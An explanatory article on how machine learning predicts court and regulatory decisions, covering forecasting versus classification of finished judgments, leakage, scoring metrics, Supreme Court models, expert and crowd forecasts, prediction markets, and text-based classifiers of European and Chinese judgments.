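# How well machine learning forecasts court and regulatory decisions

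## What counts as a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

In legal judgment prediction, researchers train computer models to output the result of a legal case, such as whether a claimant wins, whether a higher court reverses a lower one, or whether a state has violated someone's rights. Lawyers were asking in the 1960s what computers could contribute to this work. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, as more courts published their decisions online and machine learning became more efficient and more popular. Researchers now apply similar methods to regulators, such as the agencies that approve drugs and grant patents.

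Many published accuracy figures are very high, mainly because the systems that achieve them usually perform an easier task. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) cites one system with 99 per cent accuracy on French courts and another with 98 per cent on the European Court of Human Rights. Of the 171 papers it reviews, only 12 clearly used information that existed before the decision, and those 12 reported accuracies between 56 and 79 per cent. Newer results are mostly in or near that range. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) forecast which of three outcomes American civil lawsuits would have, and was right 61 per cent of the time. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) correctly forecast 82 per cent of the cases in the US Supreme Court's 2024 term. Some courts are more predictable than others, but that explains little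 of the gap between 61 and 99 per cent.

A forecast is a prediction made only from information available before the decision. People who want predictions need this kind. Lera and colleagues list plaintiffs deciding whether to file, defendants weighing a settlement offer, insurers setting money aside, and litigation funders pricing other people's claims. Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) point out in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* that judges may also want forecasts, to know whether a higher court would overrule them. Forecasting also matters to legal theory. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that the law itself is a prediction of what courts will do, so a lawyer who tells a client what the law is has already made a forecast.

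Medvedeva and McBride question how far lawyers' advice can be compared with machine learning predictions. Lawyers seldom say simply "you will win", because the law may change, the court may not believe the client, or new issues may come up at the hearing. But their advice concerns the future. In machine learning, "prediction" ordinarily means assigning a label to an input, even if anyone could look that label up, and this usage causes much of the confusion in the field.

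### Three tasks under one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) distinguishes outcome identification, outcome-based judgment categorisation and outcome forecasting. One case, *Arki v Hungary*, can illustrate all three. A group of applicants complained to the Strasbourg court about cramped prison conditions. On 6 June 2014 the Court "communicated" the case to the Hungarian government, meaning that it sent a summary of the facts as the applicants described them and asked whether the conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment in breach of Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) uses this document as an example. The Court often publishes such documents years before it rules.

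Outcome identification extracts the result from a finished judgment that includes the ruling. For a case like *Arki*, a program would look for a phrase such as "there has been a violation of Article 3". According to Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, this often needs no machine learning, since a keyword search can be enough. It is still useful, for example for counting how many eviction cases end with the tenant evicted.

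Outcome-based judgment categorisation, or outcome classification, also starts from the finished judgment but withholds the ruling. For example, a model might receive only the facts section and have to classify the case as "violation" or "no violation". When the Court writes that section, it has heard the government's side and investigated the case, and it knows the outcome. It may leave out facts that turned out not to matter and stress those that did. The facts section is therefore a post-hoc feature, meaning an input created during or after the decision. It can contain leakage, which is information that would not exist or be known when a real forecast is made.

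Outcome forecasting would use the June 2014 document before the judges ruled. The applicants could then weigh their chances and might prefer to settle. The same document would not help a prisoner deciding whether to complain to Strasbourg, because the Court writes such a document only after an application arrives, and only for some 15 to 20 per cent of applications. What counts as a forecast therefore depends on who is asking and when. Medvedeva and McBride conclude that researchers should first name the intended user and then test the system on the information that user would have, such as a law firm's own written submissions.

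Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, distinguish finding information in a legal document from predicting court decisions, which they group with other predictions about the future. Finding information is comparatively easy to evaluate because there is usually a clear correct answer and the model has everything it needs to reach it.

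### How a test is built

To train a model, researchers describe each past case by its features, which are the model's inputs, and its label, which is the outcome the model should output. Features may be words and phrases from a document or facts such as the area of law and the type of plaintiff. Lera and colleagues use 98 features for every court filing. Researchers fit the model's parameters to one group of cases, the training set, then run the model on other cases, the test set, and compare its outputs with the labels. If the same cases are in both sets, the score means little because the model may have memorised the answers.

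How a study divides its cases into training and test sets also matters. Many studies choose test cases at random, so a model may train on decisions from 2019 and be tested on one from 2012. In a temporal split, every training case was decided before every test case. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of Ukrainian courts, uses the earliest 80 per cent of decisions in each period for training, the next 10 per cent for validation and the latest 10 per cent for testing. Researchers typically use the validation set to adjust a model's settings. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues train on Strasbourg cases decided up to 2019 and test on those from 2020, then do the same for earlier years.

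A forecasting study must test on cases later than those used for training, and use only information available before each decision. An earlier Strasbourg study by some of the same researchers trained on past cases and tested on later ones, but the text of every test case came from the judgment, so they still count it as classification. To meet both requirements, Lera and colleagues split their lawsuits by filing date, drop the filing that records how a case ended along with everything dated the same day or later, and compute the track records of judges and law firms only from lawsuits that had finished before the new one began.

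A score should be compared with a baseline, which is the score of a simple rule such as always predicting the most common outcome. In the lawsuits that Lera and colleagues used for testing, the most common outcome was settlement, and always predicting it would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Their model was right 61 per cent of the time, a gain of 16 points. The same 61 per cent would be nine points below the baseline at a court that decides 70 per cent of its cases one way.

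### The scores, on 100 invented appeals

Suppose a higher court hears 100 appeals, reverses the lower court in 70 and affirms it in 30. One forecaster gives every appeal a 100 per cent chance of reversal. Another gives every appeal a 70 per cent chance. A third, which has some skill, gives 60 appeals a 90 per cent chance, and the court reverses in 54 of them. It gives the other 40 a 40 per cent chance, and the court reverses in 16. For scores based on yes-or-no forecasts, any chance above one half counts as "reversed".

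| Forecaster | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reversed" | 70% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 70% chance for every appeal | 70% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 40%, depending on the appeal | 78% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

All columns except the last come from four counts. True positives (TP) are reversals the forecaster predicted correctly, and true negatives (TN) are affirmances it predicted correctly. False positives (FP) are affirmances it predicted would be reversals, and false negatives (FN) are reversals it predicted would be affirmances. For the skilled forecaster, TP = 54, TN = 24, FP = 6 and FN = 16.

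Accuracy is the share of correct calls:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Accuracy is easy to understand but can mislead. In this example, a forecaster that knows nothing about any single appeal is right 70 per cent of the time, and one with real skill is right 78 per cent of the time. Outcomes in actual courts can be just as lopsided. The US Supreme Court sides with the party that brought the appeal at least 66 per cent of the time, according to the legal analyst Adam Feldman. In the Strasbourg test for 2020, 342 of the 509 cases ended in a violation, so forecasting a violation every time would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The best forecasting model that Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues tried was right 65 per cent of the time.

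Precision and recall look at one outcome at a time:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of "reversed" forecasts that are correct, and recall is the share of actual reversals that the forecaster predicted. Raising one often lowers the other. When Lera and colleagues' model predicted a win for the plaintiff, it was right 77 per cent of the time, but it found only 40 per cent of the filings from lawsuits that plaintiffs went on to win. For settlements, its precision was lower, at 57 per cent, and its recall was higher, at 84 per cent.

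The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all outcomes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 = (F1 for reversals + F1 for affirmances) / 2

A forecaster that always predicts reversal has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1 on reversals, which gives an F1 of 0.82. It never predicts an affirmance correctly, so its F1 on affirmances is 0 by convention. The average of the two scores, called macro-F1, is 0.41. Macro-F1 gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason, since 49 per cent of the British employment claims in its data failed, 40 per cent succeeded and only 12 per cent ended another way.

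For Strasbourg in 2020, macro-F1 also gives a different result from accuracy. The model scored 0.61, while always predicting a violation would score 0.40. The model lost on accuracy partly because the researchers had trained it on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so it did not learn that violations are more common. It could tell the cases apart to some degree, but it predicted too few violations. Some papers instead report an average F1 that weights each outcome by how often it occurs. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) gives F1 scores of 0.77 for cases where the Court left the earlier decision standing and 0.57 for reversals. Its reported average is 0.69, while the macro-F1 would be 0.67.

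The Matthews correlation uses all four counts at once:

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation runs from −1, when every forecast is wrong, to 1, when every forecast is right, and 0 is no better than chance. If a forecaster always gives the same answer, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention. Mumford and colleagues used this measure in an experiment in which 41 students read the facts of Strasbourg cases on the right to a fair trial and guessed the rulings. The students were right 51 per cent of the time, in a set where 60 per cent of the cases were violations, and their Matthews correlation was 0.09, barely better than chance.

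None of these scores makes any use of how confident a forecaster was. The Brier score does. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability p and what happened, o, which is 1 for a reversal and 0 for an affirmance:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a court reverses 70 of 100 appeals, the "always reversed" forecast (p = 1) adds 0 for each of the 70 reversals and 1 for each of the 30 affirmances, for a score of 30/100 = 0.30. A constant 70 per cent forecast adds 0.3² = 0.09 for each reversal and 0.7² = 0.49 for each affirmance, for a score of (6.3 + 14.7)/100 = 0.21. Neither forecast distinguishes the appeals that will succeed from those that will fail, and the second scores better only because it doesn't treat reversal as certain. Any Brier score above 0.21 at this court is therefore worse than forecasting the court's average reversal rate every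 time.

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. In symbols, the share of cases with o = 1, among all those with forecast p, should equal p. Researchers check this by sorting forecasts into bins by probability and comparing each bin with what happened. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a good forecast must also separate likely reversals from unlikely ones. The skilled forecaster does both, and its score improves from 0.21 to 0.15 entirely because of this separation.

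A reliable probability may matter more than overall accuracy to someone deciding whether to settle, and lawyers' own estimates are often poorly calibrated. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a plaintiff more than a 90 per cent chance of winning, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when it was equally confident of a loss. Only about one filing in twenty received such a confident forecast. For probabilities in the middle of the range, accuracy fell to around one half.

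## Supreme Court forecasts from coded data, experts and crowds

The longest record of true forecasts concerns the US Supreme Court. According to Sternberg's *How to Forecast Constitutional Court Decisions?*, all earlier studies that relied only on information from before the decision dealt with this court. The Court suits forecasters because it publishes how each justice voted, most votes amount to affirming or reversing a lower court, and political scientists have spent decades coding its decisions into the Supreme Court Database.

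### How a case becomes a row

The database goes back to 1791 and describes each case with up to 240 variables, including the court the case came from, the kind of party on each side, the legal issue (384 possible values), the justices' reason for taking the case, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Stiglitz notes that coding a single term takes a team months. The database also records the result, so forecasters have to pick out the variables whose values could be known before the decision.

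In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman give each justice's vote in each case its own row. Most variables are categories with no natural order, and the researchers replace each one with a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each category. For example, the database lists 13 possible reasons for taking a case, which become 13 columns. Other columns describe the justice, such as how often he or she has voted to reverse, and how far the justice's usual ideological direction is from that of the ruling under review. By 2015 the table had 249,793 rows and 1,501 columns.

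Coding a case as data leaves out most of what lawyers would argue about. In 2003 the Court decided two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, *Grutter v. Bollinger* on the law school and *Gratz v. Bollinger* on undergraduates. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes a model that used only six variables, all of which had the same values in both cases. The model therefore forecast that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would vote to reverse in both, but she voted to reverse in *Gratz* and to affirm in *Grutter*.

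### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts past votes with a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns. At each step the algorithm tries many possible questions and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

Gini impurity = 1 − (share of votes to reverse)² − (share of votes to affirm)²

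A group's impurity is 0 if all its votes went the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly. Suppose a justice voted to reverse in 60 of 100 past cases, which gives an impurity of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The lower court's ruling was liberal in 50 of those cases, and the justice voted to reverse in 45 of them but in only 15 of the other 50. The two groups have impurities of 0.18 and 0.42, an average of 0.30. If no other question lowers the impurity further, the algorithm puts the question of whether the lower court's ruling was liberal at the top of the tree, then looks for the next question within each group.

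O'Connor's actual tree worked much like this. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, the tree forecast that she would vote to reverse, as it did for *Grutter*. If the ruling was conservative, the tree then checked other factors, including whether it came from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, whose conservative rulings she tended to affirm. Martin and colleagues warn against treating such a pattern as a cause, and suspect that it came from how the Court chose its cases.

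Single trees are unstable, because a small change in the data can produce quite different questions. A random forest reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the rows, and considering only a few randomly chosen columns at each step. The trees make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the forest combines their predictions by majority vote or averaging.

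Boosted trees grow in sequence. In the best-known version, AdaBoost, all rows start with equal weight. After each small tree, the algorithm raises the weight of the rows that the tree got wrong, so that the next tree concentrates on them. In the final vote, more accurate trees count for more:

Weight of a tree = ½ × ln[(1 − error) / error]

A tree that gets 30 per cent of the weighted rows wrong has a weight of 0.42, and one that gets 45 per cent wrong has a weight of 0.10.

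Researchers usually turn predicted votes into a case outcome by counting them, so if the model predicts that more justices will reverse than affirm, its forecast for the case is reversal. Accuracy on votes can therefore differ from accuracy on cases. A model can get four of the nine votes wrong in a unanimous reversal and still name the right outcome, while one wrong vote can be enough to get the outcome wrong in a 5–4 reversal.

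### Trees against experts in the 2002 term

One of the first tests on undecided cases compared a model with lawyers. Ruger, Kim and colleagues, in *The supreme court forecasting project*, collected forecasts from both before oral argument for every case the Court heard in its 2002 term. The same four researchers also published a shorter account (Martin and colleagues).

The model learned from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. Its six variables were the circuit, the issue, the type of petitioner (the party that brought the case to the Court), the type of respondent (the other party), whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The first two of its eleven decision trees forecast whether the Court would be unanimous in a liberal or a conservative direction. If they gave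 no clear answer, the other nine each forecast one justice's vote, and some of these used other justices' forecast votes as inputs.

The experts were 71 legal academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a justice. They forecast only cases in their own fields, and could read anything but not confer with others forecasting the same case. The model was right in 51 of 68 cases, or 75 per cent, while the experts were right in 101 of their 171 forecasts, or 59 per cent. On individual justices' votes, the model was right 67 per cent of the time and the experts 68 per cent.

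Combining the experts' forecasts narrows the model's lead. The majority view among the experts on a case was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, which is 66 per cent. That figure excludes seven cases in which two experts disagreed and no third could break the tie, and counting those as errors lowers it back to 59 per cent. The model's lead was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level over individual experts, but not over the majority view, however the researchers treated the ties.

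Most of the difference came from a few justices. The experts were good at forecasting the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst on O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. They did better than the model in the eight cases on judicial power, which mostly concerned technical questions of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly forecast a unanimous affirmance, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. Detailed legal knowledge probably helped in some cases, although eight are too few to be sure.

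The contest has two weaknesses. The researchers found a bug in the code that produced the model's forecasts and replaced the ones they had first posted online. The corrected forecasts came from the same trees, but some may differ from what the public saw before the rulings. More importantly, the researchers did not compare the model or the experts with the rule of always predicting reversal. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* puts the Court's reversal rate at 63 per cent over 35 recent terms. If the 2002 term was at all typical, the individual experts did worse than that rule would have.

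### Two centuries of votes

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices, so it could not have continued after O'Connor retired. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman wanted a model that could forecast any term, and simulated forecasting every term from 1816 to 2015. For each term, they trained a random forest on all earlier terms, tested it on the new cases, then added those cases to the training data. They grew five more trees each year and rebuilt the forest whenever a justice joined or left.

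The model correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 cases and 71.9 per cent of about 240,000 votes. For most of its history the Court did not usually reverse, and it reversed in only about 40 per cent of cases over the two centuries, so always predicting reversal would have been a poor rule. The researchers' toughest baseline predicted whichever outcome had been more common in the previous ten terms, and it got 67.5 per cent of cases and 66.2 per cent of votes right. They chose ten terms after checking which length worked best over the whole record, which gave the baseline a small advantage that no real forecaster could have had.

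The model's gain over the baseline, less than three points on cases, also varied over time. The model did best from the late nineteenth century onwards, but lost ground to both the ten-term rule and always predicting reversal after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the period most relevant to forecasting now.

*Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees* (Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, 2019) used boosting to forecast the Court's decisions and added information from oral argument. A study that Roberts published shortly after he joined the Court had suggested that this would help. In its 28 cases, the side that received more questions lost 86 per cent of the time. Kaufman and colleagues forecast 74 per cent of case outcomes correctly for the years 2005 to 2015, but they divided their cases at random, so the model could learn from cases decided in the same term as those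 it was tested on. Its forecasts also come only after argument, too late to help a party decide whether to take a case to the Court.

The justices' questions at oral argument can also mislead forecasters. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a case on police use of cellphone location records. After argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow the practice. They later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

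### The older models on the 2024 term

Scores from different periods are hard to compare because the reversal rate changes. Stiglitz, whose own language model correctly forecast 82 per cent of cases in the 2024 term, also rebuilt two of the older models and ran them on that term. The FantasySCOTUS row in the table shows the combined forecasts of players of an online prediction game.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
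|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Decision trees of Ruger and colleagues | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, with decision timing | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, without decision timing | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |

The older models beat the simple rule by about three percentage points on votes but barely differ from it on cases. Stiglitz's test term had 56 cases, so each case accounts for almost two percentage points, and the best older model beat the rule by about one case. The 75 per cent accuracy that looked impressive in 2002 would have shown almost no skill in 2024. One term is a small sample, though, and the models might do better against the rule in another term.

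The rebuilt models also differ from the originals. The 2002 design needs a long period with the same nine justices, and by 2024 the current group had sat together for only two earlier terms. When Stiglitz used that design anyway, the model got only 70 per cent of cases right. The version in the table trains on all terms since Justice Elena Kagan joined in 2010 and no longer uses one justice's forecast to make another's. Stiglitz trained the random forest on about 80,000 votes cast since 1946 instead of the whole record.

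The baseline is high because of how the Court gets its cases. Thousands of parties petition it each year, and it takes a case only if at least four justices agree. Justices who think a lower court got the law right have little reason to spend time confirming it, so they disproportionately choose cases they suspect were wrongly decided. The Court had much less control over its docket before 1925, which may help explain why it used to reverse less often. The reversal rate still varies from term to term. It was 65 per cent over the 2011 to 2016 terms and 73 per cent in 2024, so a forecaster would need to guess the rate as well as the individual cases.

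The two random-forest rows differ in whether the model uses the number of days between oral argument and the decision, a feature that Katz, Bommarito and Blackman included. The delay helps the forecast because the Court tends to decide easy cases quickly. In each of the three terms before they wrote, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions were unanimous. They defend the feature by noting that a forecaster can count the days from zero at argument and update the forecast at any time while the case is pending.

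This defence works only in part. A forecaster can know that 40 days have passed, but not that the Court will rule on day 40. In the training data, a delay of 40 days means that the justices had finished by then, probably because they agreed, whereas in a pending case it means only that they have not finished yet. The full delay is known only once the Court rules, so a test that uses it does not measure what a client could have learned after the argument. Stiglitz regards this as a kind of leakage, at least for some purposes. Restricting the model to features known at the time of argument lowered its score from 75 to 73 per cent, the same as always predicting reversal.

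### Crowds

FantasySCOTUS began in 2009 as a Supreme Court fantasy league. Players forecast how each justice will vote, earn points for correct answers, and can change their forecasts until shortly before the decision. Entry is free and open to anyone, and the first prize has ranged from a golden gavel to $10,000.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed more than 600,000 forecasts by 7,284 league players on 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms. Most players took part for only one term, and only six people played in all six. A simple majority of players got 66.4 per cent of cases right, compared with 64.6 per cent for always predicting reversal, so the size of the crowd alone added little.

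Choosing the right players improved accuracy much more. Katz and colleagues tested 277,201 ways of building a crowd, which differed in how many top-ranked players they included, how much experience they required and how they weighted each player. Every method used only players' records from earlier cases. The best method reached 80.8 per cent accuracy. It used the 22 most accurate players who had already forecast at least five cases and weighted each by e^(−0.1 × rank), so the top player counted about eight times as much as the twenty-second.

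The paper's headline figure of 80.8 per cent overstates what a forecaster would have achieved, because nobody could have known in 2011 which of the 277,201 methods would be best. The average method is a fairer guide. It beat the baseline by 9.5 points, for an accuracy of about 74 per cent, and all but eight of the methods beat the baseline at predicting cases. This is good evidence that experienced players with strong records make useful forecasts, even if the exact method of combining them matters less.

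In the 2024 term the crowd predicted 76 per cent of cases correctly, only about two cases more than always predicting reversal would have. Its advantage was much larger on individual votes, where it got 81 per cent right against 65 per cent. According to Stiglitz's breakdown, the players got eight of the nine 6–3 cases right but only half of the ten 7–2 cases. Many 6–3 decisions follow the split between the Court's conservatives and liberals, so a player who knows the justices can forecast all nine votes. The crowd also had more information than the models in the table, since players could read news commentary, listen to the argument and wait months before settling on an answer.

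Blackman, who founded the league, now keeps it going mostly as a novelty. In *Justice Alito*, a 2026 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that the best players had been right in up to 85 per cent of cases, and that interest faded partly because newer appointments had made the Court easier to predict. He and his colleagues stopped coding cases for their algorithm because it took too much time. He thinks an AI agent now does far better without that preparation.

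### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 40 cents then implies a 40 per cent chance. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so the price combines what many people know, weighted by how much money they are willing to risk.

The largest market on a court ruling up to March 2026 was on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about whether an emergency-powers law allowed the president to impose sweeping tariffs. The two biggest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, opened contracts on 2 September 2025, and traders staked more than $10 million. Until the argument on 5 November, prices mostly implied a 35 to 50 per cent chance that the government would win, and the written briefs hardly moved them. While the government's lawyer was speaking, the implied chance fell from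 about 40 per cent to 18 per cent, then settled near 25 per cent. The Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026.

The market moved in the right direction, and its Brier score for this event improved from 0.16 before the argument to about 0.06 after it. But one event is weak evidence of calibration, because a market that gave the government a 25 per cent chance could have been well calibrated even if the government had won. Checking calibration takes many settled contracts at similar prices, and markets of this size on court rulings are new.

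When people trade on rulings in a small market, one wealthy trader can move the price, and someone with an interest in the case could do so to make a result look likely. Contracts also have to settle as "yes" or "no", while the Court can dismiss a case, send it back on procedural grounds or split so that no single opinion has a majority. The justices and their clerks also know the likely result long before the public does, and a market lets anyone who learns it profit.

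American regulators have so far focused on registration. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission accused Polymarket of running an unregistered exchange, and the company had to pay $1.4 million and close certain markets. Polymarket has since won approval to offer contracts to Americans through brokers, and Kalshi operates as a federally regulated exchange.

### The German Constitutional Court

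Sternberg tested whether similar methods work at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court keeps most individual votes secret, so a model has to predict the outcome directly from the case. Past rulings also have a weaker formal role in German law than in American law, which could make decisions less regular.

The study covers 2,910 proceedings that the court decided between 1972 and 2010. Of these, 1,941 were complaints by people who said the state had violated their constitutional rights, 760 were requests from lower courts to review a law, and 209 were mainly political disputes, such as challenges by the parliamentary opposition to government legislation. Sternberg trained a separate random forest for each group on nine variables. Five described the legal setting, such as the issue and the type of decision, and four described the politics, including the court's ideological position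 and the popularity of the opposition.

When Sternberg picked the test cases at random, the forests were right 76.4 per cent of the time, against 56.5 per cent for always predicting the more common outcome. With the legal variables alone, accuracy was 68.5 per cent. Sternberg concluded that political context helps predict what the court does.

In an appendix, Sternberg trains the models on cases before 2005 and tests them on later ones, and the results are much weaker. For complaints, accuracy fell from 74 to 59 per cent, and the political variables added nothing. For political disputes, it fell from 77 to 55 per cent, and the political variables helped in only one of 33 cases. He gives no baseline for the later cases, but he does report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a model agrees with the outcomes no more often than chance and 1 when it always agrees. For complaints, kappa fell from 0.49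 to 0.13.

Only the score for the lower courts' requests held up, at 82 per cent, and that result may be a mistake. The score with legal variables alone, 75.26 per cent, is identical to the score from the random split. That figure and the 82 per cent are also both consistent with a test set of 190 cases, the size of the random one. The most likely explanation is that at least part of this row comes from the random split.

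A plaintiff deciding whether to file could not have used two of the inputs, although Sternberg writes that all of them were public on the day of filing. One records whether the court held an oral hearing, and the other measures the opposition's popularity at the time of the decision. A forecast made later, but before the ruling, could use both.

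## Prediction from the text of judgments, and how the outcome leaks in

Few courts have anything like the Supreme Court Database, but many publish their judgments online. A judgment describes the case and gives its result, so training a model on these texts spares researchers months of coding cases by hand and lets them study thousands or even millions of cases. Most of the very high scores in legal judgment prediction come from this work, which classifies cases already decided rather than forecasting future decisions.

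### Building a classifier from judgments

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) made the method widely known. It used 584 of the court's cases on three rights: freedom from torture and degrading treatment (Article 3), a fair trial (Article 6), and respect for private and family life (Article 8). The researchers chose the cases so that the court had found a violation in exactly half.

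Strasbourg judgments set out the procedure, the facts, the legal arguments and the ruling, in that order. Part of the facts section, "the circumstances of the case", gives the applicant's story. Aletras and colleagues first separated these parts with regular expressions, which are search patterns that can find text such as standard headings, and removed the ruling.

The next step turns the text into numbers. The researchers put everything in lower case, removed very common words such as "the" and "for", and counted N-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. "The officers beat the applicant for several hours" becomes "officers beat applicant several hours", which contains five single words, four pairs, three runs of three and two runs of four. The researchers kept the 2,000 most frequent N-grams, so each case became a list of 2,000 frequencies. Many later studies also give less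 weight to phrases that occur in many documents. In its simplest form, this weighting, known as TF-IDF, is

Weight of a phrase in a case = frequency in the case × ln(number of cases / number of cases containing the phrase)

A phrase that occurs in every case gets a weight of zero, because it cannot help to tell cases apart.

The third step is training. Aletras and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each case a score:

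Score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀x₂₀₀₀

Here x₁ is the frequency of the first N-gram in the case, w₁ is the weight the model has learned for it, and b is a constant. A positive score means "violation" and a negative one "no violation". Training looks for weights that separate the two groups of past cases by the widest possible margin, with a penalty for cases on the wrong side. Since each phrase has a single weight, researchers can see which phrases push the model towards each outcome.

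The researchers also grouped N-grams that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 topics and trained models on those topics. To test the models, they divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

| Input to the model | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances of the case | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
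| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Both | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The 79 per cent figure made headlines. Guessing would have been right half the time on this balanced set. But about two-thirds of the judgments in the Court's database find a violation, so on a representative sample the margin over always predicting a violation would be much smaller. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, part of the score also came from mistakenly leaving some of the Court's own arguments, including references to the outcome, in the input. A later study that corrected this and covered nine articles averaged 75 per cent.

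Some of the patterns the model learned did reflect real law. Under Article 3, a topic about long prison sentences pointed towards "no violation", and under Article 6, a topic about states failing to enforce their own courts' judgments pointed towards "violation". Both match well-established trends in the Court's decisions, which an applicant's lawyer could have known in advance.

### Larger datasets and higher scores

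Phrase counts lose most of what a sentence means. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras applied BERT, one of the first widely used transformers, to about 11,500 Strasbourg cases in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019). BERT had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and they trained it further to predict whether the Court had found any violation.

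BERT can process only 512 word pieces at a time, while the facts in the test cases averaged almost 2,600 words. When the researchers cut off the text beyond that limit, BERT did worse than always predicting a violation. They then built a hierarchical version that processes each numbered paragraph of the facts separately and produces one embedding per paragraph. A second layer learns how much attention to give each paragraph and combines the embeddings into one for the case. A final layer uses this to calculate the probability of a violation.

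This model reached a macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for an SVM on phrase counts and 0.40 for always predicting a violation. It was trained on cases from 1959 to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018. This split by date improved on the random split in the 2016 study, which *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) criticises as less realistic, but the facts still came from finished judgments. The gain has not held up everywhere. *The Judge Variable* (2025) lists two transformer studies from 2024 on Strasbourg data that scored only about 0.69 and 0.71.

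Chalkidis and colleagues also examined which words another of their neural networks weighted heavily in a case of police violence. These included "concussion" and "bruises", but also "Kharkiv", the Ukrainian city where the events took place. Replacing all names and places with general labels lowered the hierarchical model's score by about two points, to 0.80, so most of its performance did not depend on knowing the country or city involved.

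The largest dataset comes from China. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, started with 5.7 million criminal documents from the national judgments website and kept 2,676,075 cases with a single defendant. Given the description of the facts, a model has to predict the charge (one of 202), the relevant articles of the criminal law and the prison term. Simple models chose the right charge in 94 to 98 per cent of test cases.

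Predicting the charge is much easier than forecasting a verdict, because the descriptions often more or less name the offence. *A Multi-Source Heterogeneous Knowledge Injected Prompt Learning Method for Legal Charge Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a defendant who "stole a black Apple 7PLUS mobile phone", for which the correct label is theft. The labels do not include whether the court convicts, and a defendant would normally learn the charge from the prosecutor long before the judgment. The ten most common charges cover 79 per cent of cases. The neural network that got 97.6 per cent of charges right did well on these common offences but failed on most rare ones, and on average it found only about a fifth of the cases for each charge (a macro-recall of 21 per cent).

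A competition based on the same data added a second test on 35,922 newly published documents, according to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018). This prevented teams from adjusting their models to the test cases, but the new documents were also judgments.

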